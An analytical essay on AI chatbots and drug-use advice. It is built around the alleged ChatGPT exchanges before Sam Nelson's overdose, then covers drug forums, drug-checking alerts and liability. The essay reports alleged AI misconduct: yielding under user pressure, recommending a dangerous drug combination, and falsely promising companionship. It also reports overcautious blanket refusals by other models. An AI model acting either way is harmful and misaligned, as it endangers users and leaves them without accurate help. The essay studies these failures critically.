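Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025. A toxicology report attributed his death to a combination of alcohol, kratom and Xanax, according to DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose*. Kratom is a plant product with opioid-like effects, and Xanax is a brand of alprazolam, the benzodiazepine in the two cychlorphine cases. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his chat logs to the news site SFGATE. WTAM's *Teen Died Of Overdose After Using AI Chatbot As His 'Drug Buddy'* (2026) summarises SFGATE's findings. On 12 May 2026, Turner-Scott and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief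 executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

The following account is the parents' allegation, not a court's finding. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) gives the fullest description of their 57-page complaint. Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023, mainly for homework, and in January 2024 started asking whether he could safely combine various substances. ChatGPT declined at first, and a screenshot from April 2024 shows one refusal. The parents allege that this changed after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and that the answers became steadily more specific. Nelson also pressed for specific answers, and in one exchange that DoubleBlind reproduces, he asked for actual numbers and no dodging.

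On the day he died, Nelson had taken kratom and felt sick. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT acknowledged he had taken too much, then suggested an amount of Xanax to take for the nausea. Earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had said that mixing sedatives to reach a certain state is "how people stop breathing". As his symptoms worsened, it allegedly did not recommend medical help and offered to troubleshoot further if he still felt sick after an hour.

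Reports differ on whether ChatGPT warned him. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* describes ChatGPT recommending a combination "without warning of risk", and a lawyer for the parents makes a similar statement in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. But Gizmodo reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that mixing drugs like Xanax with other sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. Most likely, ChatGPT warned him about such mixtures in general but not when it suggested he take this one.

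The parents also blame OpenAI's design of ChatGPT. They allege that it had stored a note that Nelson had a "severe" substance use disorder and used it to personalise its answers instead of directing him to help. It allegedly backed down when he objected to its advice. They also allege that the model processed only a limited stretch of the preceding conversation, so earlier refusals and warnings were no longer included. In the months before his death, Nelson was exchanging about 1,400 messages a month with ChatGPT.

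OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company said that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, and that its current safeguards are designed to handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help. OpenAI did not confirm or dispute the specific messages in the statement. If that version is gone, the case is evidence of how one product failed in 2025, and newer versions would need their own tests.

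Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the parents, lists the lawsuit as active in an entry last updated on the day of filing. NDTV's *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026) reports that Turner-Scott took the matter to the US Congress in September 2026, asking who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice.

### What the exchange lacked

If the complaint is accurate, several of the drug communities' best-known practices would not have helped. Toxicology found the drug that Nelson and ChatGPT had been discussing, so nothing suggests that a reagent test or a test strip would have detected anything unexpected. Starting with a small amount is a poor test of a combination when the other drugs are already in the body and may still be taking effect. Better calibration would also have done little, because an answer given with "80% confidence" would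 still have recommended the Xanax.

TripSit's combination chart attaches a risk level to each pair of drugs, so a reader who looks up a pair sees the warning when deciding whether to combine them. ChatGPT's alleged warning was general and came earlier in the conversation, so Nelson would have had to connect it to the later suggestion himself. The chart also gives the same answer no matter how often someone asks or how annoyed they get. A chatbot that backs down under pressure lets a worried user keep asking until it gives a more reassuring answer.

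The chart would have worked only if Nelson had looked up everything he had taken. Alcohol was part of the fatal mixture, so an adviser who didn't know he had been drinking would have assessed the wrong combination. A person answering on a live chat would have good reason to ask what else he had taken before suggesting anything.

The exchange also did not include a second person. Some drug users keep a companion nearby when they are unsure of a batch, and people taking psychedelics sometimes have a trip sitter. A companion can notice slow breathing and call an ambulance even when the user no longer can. The complaint quotes ChatGPT assuring Nelson that it was there whenever he needed to talk. ChatGPT was promising company when it had no way of seeing his condition, which is a worse misuse of the first person than an unfounded "I'm not sure".

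Nelson seems to have had no reason to look for a second opinion. When his mother questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he replied that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right", according to the complaint as described in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). Erowid's staff tell readers that some of their reports may be fabricated, and TripSit's helpers describe themselves as untrained, so readers of either site have at least some warning that the advice could be wrong.

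None of this shows that he would have lived. People ignore charts and companions, and he had allegedly already received one warning. But developers can test for the failure the complaint describes. They can take a conversation in which the model has called a kind of mixture dangerous, continue it for an hour with a user who feels unwell and impatient, and check whether the model later recommends the same kind of mixture.

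### Drugbot and dib

A general chatbot draws on whatever was in its training data. Drugbot in Britain and dib in Australia, which were built to answer questions about drugs, both rely on restricted sources. Their testers included clinicians and people who have used drugs.

HRIPBench's retrieval round suggests that using a small set of vetted texts can make answers more accurate but leave more questions unanswered. That may be acceptable for a purpose-built service, provided it tells users when its sources don't cover their question. For instance, a service whose texts predate the orphines would have nothing about them to retrieve, and users could mistake that lack of information for a finding of no danger.

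The choice of testers matters because a second reviewer, like a second chemical test, should be able to catch errors the first one misses. A clinician is well placed to notice that an answer gets a drug interaction wrong. Someone who has used drugs may be quicker to notice that it assumes access to a nurse, an accurate scale or a tablet of known strength. For example, a clinician might accept the phrase "under medical supervision" because supervision is available where they work, while someone who has used drugs might object that it often isn't available. This benefit is inferred from how checks combine, and a service would have to record which errors each group found to show that it holds in practice.

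Reviewers also usually see only a sample of answers. If they read 200 replies to single questions, they will learn little about replies late in a long conversation, where the worst advice appeared, according to the Nelson complaint. A service that limited the length of conversations, or went back to its sources afresh for each question, would be easier to test, but it would lose what the user had said earlier about drinking.

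### Whether a chatbot should refuse

Nelson's parents want OpenAI to program ChatGPT to refuse questions about illicit drugs and to end conversations automatically during medical crises. Turner-Scott told CBS News that the company had removed programming that could have stopped the conversation. On this view, refusing to answer prevents harm. ChatGPT refused to help in early 2024, and the harm came after it stopped refusing.

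Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They consider a model misaligned with public health if it often declines relevant questions, and they argue that models' safeguards may reflect a prohibitionist attitude that censors vital information. Not everyone can go to a doctor, so a refusal may delay help or lead someone to a worse source. The San Francisco AIDS Foundation takes the same side in an article on GHB, asking in the title why AI won't give safer use tips.

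Much of the disagreement is about what people do after a refusal. Let $h_a$ be the risk of serious harm to someone who takes a drug on the chatbot's advice, and $h_o$ the risk to someone who takes it after consulting another source. If a share $q$ of those who would have gone ahead give up the plan because of the refusal, refusing reduces harm when

$$(1-q)\,h_o < h_a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > 1 - \frac{h_a}{h_o}$$

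Suppose the chatbot's advice leads to serious harm in 2 cases per 1,000 and the alternative in 3. Refusing to answer then reduces serious harm only if more than a third of people give up. If the chatbot's advice instead leads to serious harm in 4 cases per 1,000, refusing reduces it even if nobody gives up.

HRIPBench does not provide these figures, because it compares models with reference texts rather than with whatever a person would otherwise have consulted. The Nelson case doesn't provide them either. He kept asking after the early refusals, so they did not end his interest in drugs, but they may have held him back for a while. How he would have acted if the refusals had continued is unknown.

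Both sides can agree that an indiscriminate no is uninformative. OpenBio-70B answered no to most of the yes-or-no questions. The published figures imply that no was the right answer to about 52% of them, and that OpenBio's no answers were right about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for o4-mini. A user who gets a no from OpenBio learns almost nothing about whether this plan is riskier than the last one, and may reasonably stop listening before it gives an answer that matters.

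In their complaint, the parents also object to a principle that sounds like harm reduction. OpenAI's published instructions for its models allegedly told GPT-4o to "inform, not influence" on subjects such as drug use, and to avoid seeming judgemental or preachy. Drug-checking staff also avoid lecturing people, but they try to influence what happens next by suggesting a smaller amount, a companion or a call for help. A chatbot that only supplies the facts a person requests avoids lecturing too, but it leaves out the advice meant to reduce harm.

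A system could refuse to state a dose and still explain which symptoms are an emergency. Ending the conversation without warning during a crisis would be dangerous, so the last message would have to tell the person, or anyone nearby, to call an ambulance.

A developer could also write a narrower fixed rule that has separate software block any suggestion to add a drug if a vetted chart rates it as dangerous with something the user has mentioned. If the allegations are accurate, such a rule might have stopped the recommendation to Nelson without making the system refuse every earlier question. It would have worked only if the chart covered that combination and somebody had asked what else he had taken.

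## Who corrects mistakes and who answers for them

A fixed rule can stop an AI system from making a mistake that someone foresaw. Other mistakes reach readers, and then someone has to notice them, correct them and tell the people who saw them. On a drug forum any reader can post a correction, and a drug-checking service can warn a whole city, but an AI system's answer usually has only one reader.

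### Corrections under the post

Bad advice on a forum is public, so people who know better can reply to it. The review *Web-Based Forums for People Experiencing Substance Use or Gambling Disorders* describes a forum user who suggested another drug to deal with codeine addiction. Someone quickly replied, "be careful with rubbish advice". *Codeine Addiction and Internet Forum Use and Support* calls replies that may offset poor advice "counterbalancing comments", but the study did not assess how good the advice was.

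Suppose 50 people read a dangerous post, and each has a 5% chance of spotting the error and replying. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them posts a correction is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

When someone corrects a forum post, the correction stays beside the error for later readers, but people who read the post earlier may never come back. If the whole forum believes the same myth, almost certainly no one will correct it, however many people read the post.

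Moderators add a second layer of correction. Wang, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Challenges in Content Moderation for People Who Use Drugs (PWUD)*, interviewed seven volunteer moderators of three drug forums on Reddit, the largest of which had over a million subscribers. One used to remove any post whose writer mentioned taking certain dangerous combinations, but now sometimes leaves such posts up because several replies calling it a bad idea may persuade the writer more than a removal notice would. Moderators still remove egregiously dangerous advice, such as telling a beginner to take a very large amount, and they try to explain removals to the people affected.

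More replies don't help if nobody has the necessary evidence. *Harm reduction and knowledge exchange* (Soussan and Kjellgren, 2014) reports that forum members asked experienced users to identify substances from photographs or descriptions. The Reddit moderators restrict these requests and direct people to reagent tests or laboratories, because one substance can look very different from batch to batch.

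The moderators rely on an automated filter that matches words and patterns, and it makes mistakes. It removed a question about how long a drug stays in the blood, apparently because the forum bans discussion of drug tests. Another rule still matched a misspelling that spammers had stopped using. The filter is strict partly because Reddit bans discussion of where to buy drugs and has closed forums that broke the ban. The ban protects the company from legal trouble, but it can also block safety warnings. One moderator thought that letting members review sellers, as they could before 2017, would expose bad batches sooner.

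Regular members build reputations under their usernames, which help others decide whom to believe. Careless advice can damage a good reputation, and anyone can look up a member's earlier posts. An AI system's record is scattered across conversations that other users can't read.

It is uncertain how much these practices protect people. The seven moderators were describing their own work, and nobody measured whether corrections changed readers' drug use. Nine of the 14 papers in the forum review covered forums with moderators, but it was unclear how actively those moderators countered misinformation.

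### From one tablet to a public warning

Masterton and colleagues note that drug-checking services often warn more people than the one who handed in the sample. *From Sample to Signal* (Harvey, 2025) follows one tablet through the system in New South Wales, where the state government trialled drug checking at music festivals. The analyst found that the tablet contained a high dose of MDMA, the drug people expect in ecstasy. Earlier tablets of the same design had contained a nitazene, so staff also tested this one with a nitazene strip, and the result was negative.

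Staff then assessed the risk to everyone else. At 5.15 pm the festival's medical service knew of no one harmed by such tablets. This was the only such tablet anyone had brought in, the earlier finding was already well known, and the evening was cold, which makes overheating less likely. Staff gave the result to the person who had brought the tablet and alerted the medical and crowd-care teams on site. They decided against an immediate announcement and planned a public warning for the next business day. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on a type of test strip that misses some nitazenes, and laboratory confirmation came only after the event.

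Warnings can go out quickly at weekends and holidays too. The service found high-dose tablets at another festival on 29 and 30 December 2025. Hedgman's *NSW Health issues urgent warning over high-dose MDMA tablets circulating statewide* describes a warning issued as people prepared for New Year's Eve. Western Plains App's *Health warning* (2026) carried it to readers in the west of the state early on 1 January.

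A prompt warning may still fail to prevent harm. NSW Health's *Warning* (2026), issued on 3 February, covered high-dose tablets found at several festivals that summer. Beckett's *Warning for Kiwis after suspected mass MDMA overdose in Australia* (2026) reports that a man died and six other people went to hospital after falling ill at a Sydney festival the following weekend. It is unknown whether they had seen the warning or taken any of the tablets it described.

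In December 2014, British officials did not pass on a warning about lethal tablets. The Guardian's *‘Superman’ pill deaths spark calls for dangerous-drugs alert system* (2015) gives the timings. On 18 December, staff at the Dutch monitoring system learned that pink tablets sold as ecstasy contained a lethal amount of a different drug, PMMA. The next day they issued a usefully specific warning on national television that the dangerous tablets had a Superman logo on both sides, while similar ones had it on one side only. The EU's drugs agency issued its own alert on 20 December, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Facilitate recreational drug testing to help save lives*. The first of four deaths in Britain linked to the tablets came on 24 December.

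Public Health England, the responsible agency, knew of the Dutch warning but issued no alert. It argued that alerts need good intelligence and that there was no evidence the tablets had reached Britain. Fiona Measham, a criminologist who tested drugs at nightclubs, heard about them on 19 December and got a Manchester club to warn its 145,000 Twitter followers that night. The University of Kent's *Warnings on killer ecstasy pills not heeded* describes how user-run websites also spread the news. The Dutch scientists believe their warning drove the tablets off the market and that nobody in the Netherlands was harmed. They may be right, but the sellers might also have sent their remaining stock abroad.

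The New South Wales early-warning system draws on samples from festival-goers, seized drugs, and referrals from clinicians who treat severe or unusual poisonings. Cairns, Raubenheimer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the New South Wales Music Festival Drug Checking Trial*, concluded that the trial had improved this system. The trial's drug checking service analysed 1,475 samples from visitors to 12 festivals, and 8.1% contained something unexpected.

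### How harmful were the drug websites?

Public correction does not guarantee good advice. Three Boston doctors, Boyer, Shannon and Hibberd (2001), published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about seven websites that gave practical information on illegal drugs. Experts assessed the sites' advice on treating drugs' ill effects without knowing its source. They agreed closely with one another and found potentially harmful recommendations on every site.

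Such errors are serious because someone looking for this advice may already be ill. But the result doesn't show how common bad recommendations were, because a site with a few counted the same as a site full of them. The letter also doesn't include a comparable assessment of official websites.

The letter criticised Erowid, and Erowid (2001) replied with *Web Sites with Misinformation about Illicit Drugs*. The journal declined to print the reply, citing lack of space, so Erowid published it in its own newsletter. One dispute was over whether a certain medicine could react dangerously with ecstasy. Erowid cited published research, along with dozens of user reports that showed no sign of the reaction. Those reports are weak evidence because of survivorship bias.

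Erowid had a stronger case about a student survey. The doctors had quoted its finding that 27% of students who looked up drugs online said this made them more likely to use drugs, but left out that another 27% said it made them less likely. The survey covered 94 college students, 24% of whom had looked up drugs online, so each 27% represents about six people.

The doctors then interviewed 12 young patients who had read about drugs online. Boyer, Shannon and Hibberd (2005) report in *The Internet and Psychoactive Substance Use Among Innovative Drug Users* that all 12 had changed their drug use as a result. Eight described steps meant to reduce risk, such as choosing drugs they believed were safe or purer. Eight of the 12 had also started using at least one drug. Only one patient had checked the information in medical textbooks, and another said of a combination, "There wasn't anything that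 told me" it was dangerous. Twelve patients from substance-abuse and emergency care can't show what most readers do, but their accounts suggest that online advice can be both protective and harmful.

Later research on forums is similarly mixed. Soussan and Kjellgren read 13,082 posts in 60 busy threads on Bluelight and two other forums, and concluded that members were mainly concerned with safety, not with recruiting new users. Their study did not assess whether the posts were accurate. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, Siuda and Matuszewski (2026) had four psychiatrists rate 25 posts from a large Polish forum. The psychiatrists judged the quality moderate overall and gave the lowest marks for how well posts guided dosing and encouraged people to see a specialist.

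Siuda and Matuszewski chose the 25 posts for variety, so the ratings don't represent the whole forum. The psychiatrists also rated each post individually, so a correction further down the thread would not have raised its score. In the Dutch comparison, about one in seven statements about ecstasy tablets was dangerous. Together, these studies suggest that forums produce a good deal of sound information, along with errors that correction has not removed.

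### A mistake with one reader

When an AI system gives bad advice in a private conversation, nobody else is there to point out the mistake, and the user probably asked because they didn't know the answer. Suppose a system reads a wall anchor's load limit as kilograms when the manufacturer's table lists it in pounds, so the limit it gives is 2.2 times too high. If 3,000 people ask about that anchor, each sees the error alone, whereas on a forum the first person to check the table could tell the others.

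Unlike a forum, a developer that learns of a mistake can make a single repair that corrects the answer for everyone who asks afterwards. Users can often mark an answer as bad, but the company sees that feedback and other users do not. Clinicians may notice harm that users do not report. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, write that poison control centres and emergency departments have already seen patients who acted on chatbots' advice about drug interactions. Clinicians there could report these cases to a shared system, as clinicians in New South Wales do with unusual poisonings.

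There are also public records of AI incidents, such as the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which includes the lawsuit over Sam Nelson's death. These records evidently need correcting too. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* simplifies his parents' complaint to an allegation that ChatGPT advised him to combine three drugs. The entry first presents the link to his death as an allegation, then classifies the case as one in which the system "directly led to harm".

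Such an entry can help researchers count and compare incidents, but people can't learn from it whether they received the same bad advice. A drug alert is a better model for informing them. CanTEST's *Metonitazene and protonitazene found in ‘opioid’ capsule* (2025), a notice from a checking service in Canberra, describes the capsule, what its owner expected, what the analysis found and what to do about a possible overdose. A notice about the anchor could be as plain: "From 3 to 17 March, our system gave this anchor's limit in kilograms instead of pounds. The true limit is less than half our figure. If you used it, unload the shelf and check the maker's table."

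A drug-checking service cannot know who holds the other tablets. An AI developer that keeps records of conversations might be able to find everyone who received the wrong figure and write to them. Few people would object to a message about a wall anchor, but one about their drug use could expose them if someone else read it. Etkin and Joralemon warn that tracking individuals discourages people from seeking help, and they recommend looking for patterns across many users and setting up voluntary reporting channels. A developer could also show the correction inside the original conversation, but someone who never reopened it would miss the warning.

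### Permission to use what the communities know

AI developers can also use drug communities' posts in their own systems, and the communities may not agree to it. Erowid's *Details about Providing an Email Address* forbids training AI on the site's trip reports, or mining them, without written approval. A company whose product summarised 40 of those reports would need permission even if the summary carefully attributed each claim.

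Mark Tudor and Ivan Ezquerra-Romano argue in *Curated, Not Scraped*, an article for Drug Science, that "public availability is not the same as consent". They point out that someone who posts on a drug forum may want help from peers without wanting a company to use their words. They also object that automated copying collects outdated guidance, jokes and marketing along with good information. They want experts to select, check, date and attribute the material before a chatbot can use it, though copied posts could still alert those experts to new slang or unexpected harms. Both writers work for Substancy, a company that builds digital tools for harm reduction, so they have a commercial interest in this approach.

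If a forum member rebuts a post or a site revises a page after a developer has copied it, the copy won't include the correction. A site that permits copying could require the developer to keep the copy up to date, which would benefit the chatbot's users as well as the people who wrote the material.

It is less clear whose permission is enough. Erowid claims copyright in all its reports, but its approval is not the writers' consent. Very few of the writers left an email address. Siuda and Matuszewski got permission from the Polish forum's administrators before copying nearly 1.8 million posts. They later decided not to publish the full text of the 25 rated posts, because readers might identify the writers.

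Requiring consent from every writer could leave an AI system with no information about a danger that users had already discovered, because forum posts may be the only evidence about a rare drug. People who post warnings presumably want others to see them, so a developer could start by asking communities for permission to use warnings and leave personal stories out.

### What a doctor may say

Nobody has settled what standard an AI system should meet when it answers questions about illegal drugs. Etkin and Joralemon propose starting from the rules for American doctors. Doctors risk prosecution if they prescribe a drug in Schedule I, the most restricted legal category, but federal law does not prohibit them from counselling a patient who uses one. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends education on safer use. Courts have held that doctors must warn patients about dangerous interactions,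 including those with illegal drugs they already take.

Under this approach, an AI system should explain how to test a sample for fentanyl but not how to manufacture a drug. It should answer questions about dangerous drug interactions and refer people to specialists and harm reduction services, so that it is not their only source of information. Etkin and Joralemon oppose blanket refusals, as does HRIPBench.

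The comparison with doctors leaves out some of what makes their advice safer. A doctor can examine the patient, ask what else they have taken and see them again. A doctor can also lose their licence for bad advice. The examples of testing and manufacturing are also easier than many real questions. Someone who asks how much of substance X to take might be trying to avoid an overdose or deciding whether to try it for the first time, and may not say which.

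Malpractice law doesn't apply to software, and according to Etkin and Joralemon, no court has yet defined what a reasonable AI system would do. Chatbots also lack the legal protections that cover needle exchange workers and poison control centres. Product liability could fill part of the gap. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if the company was not careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim proceed, without establishing that the chatbot was defective.

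Etkin and Joralemon expect courts to ask whether a system gave unsafe guidance that people would foreseeably rely on, regardless of what anyone intended. Developers who might have to pay for harm have a reason to fix dangerous answers. They may also be tempted to refuse every question about drugs, since the harm that follows a refusal is harder to trace to them.

### Whose job is the checking?

A serious objection to comparing AI users with drug users is that their suppliers differ. Drug users test their own drugs because their suppliers break the law, answer to no one and will not recall a bad batch. AI developers are known companies whose engineers can change the product. Asking their users to check answers is like asking a pharmacy's customers to bring their own test strips. It could save the company the expense of fixing its product and give it an excuse when something goes wrong. Checking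 would also be hardest for the people who know least about the subject.

Social media companies have already shifted work to their users. Wang and colleagues cite research on tools that let people adjust how a platform filters content for them. Users valued the control, but the tools moved labour and responsibility from institutions to individuals. Reddit sets rules that limit its legal risk, and unpaid volunteers on its drug forums try to keep safety information available within those rules.

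The objection is right about the misread table. The developer might find and fix the error in an hour. If all 3,000 users instead spent five minutes checking the manufacturer's table, that would take a total of 250 hours. Most would not check. If only 1% did, about the rate at which people clicked the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, 2,970 people would use the wrong figure.

But some errors remain no matter who is liable. Suppose 10% of the 3,000 are mistaken about what their wall is made of. After the developer corrects the units, 300 people still have a figure for the wrong kind of wall, and only someone who examines the wall can discover the mistake. A court may award money for an injury, but only after the shelf has fallen. Customers of a regulated pharmacy also read the label before taking a tablet, and the pharmacist remains responsible for what is in the bottle.

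This reply justifies asking users to check when they can see something the developer can't, or when a mistake would be so harmful that a second look is worthwhile even after the developer has tested the system. It doesn't justify adding a notice about a known fault instead of fixing it. If courts do ask what reliance was foreseeable, a company that knows hardly anyone acts on its notice should not escape responsibility by pointing to it. It is uncertain how courts would treat a specific, well-placed request to check.

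Developers could also use one person's check to help protect others, as a drug-checking service does when it issues a public warning after testing one person's tablet. A builder who drills a test hole and finds hollow plasterboard has learned only about that wall. But if the builder checks the manufacturer's table and finds a figure in pounds where the system wrote kilograms, the fault is in the system, and the builder needs a way to report it so that the developer can fix it and warn other users.
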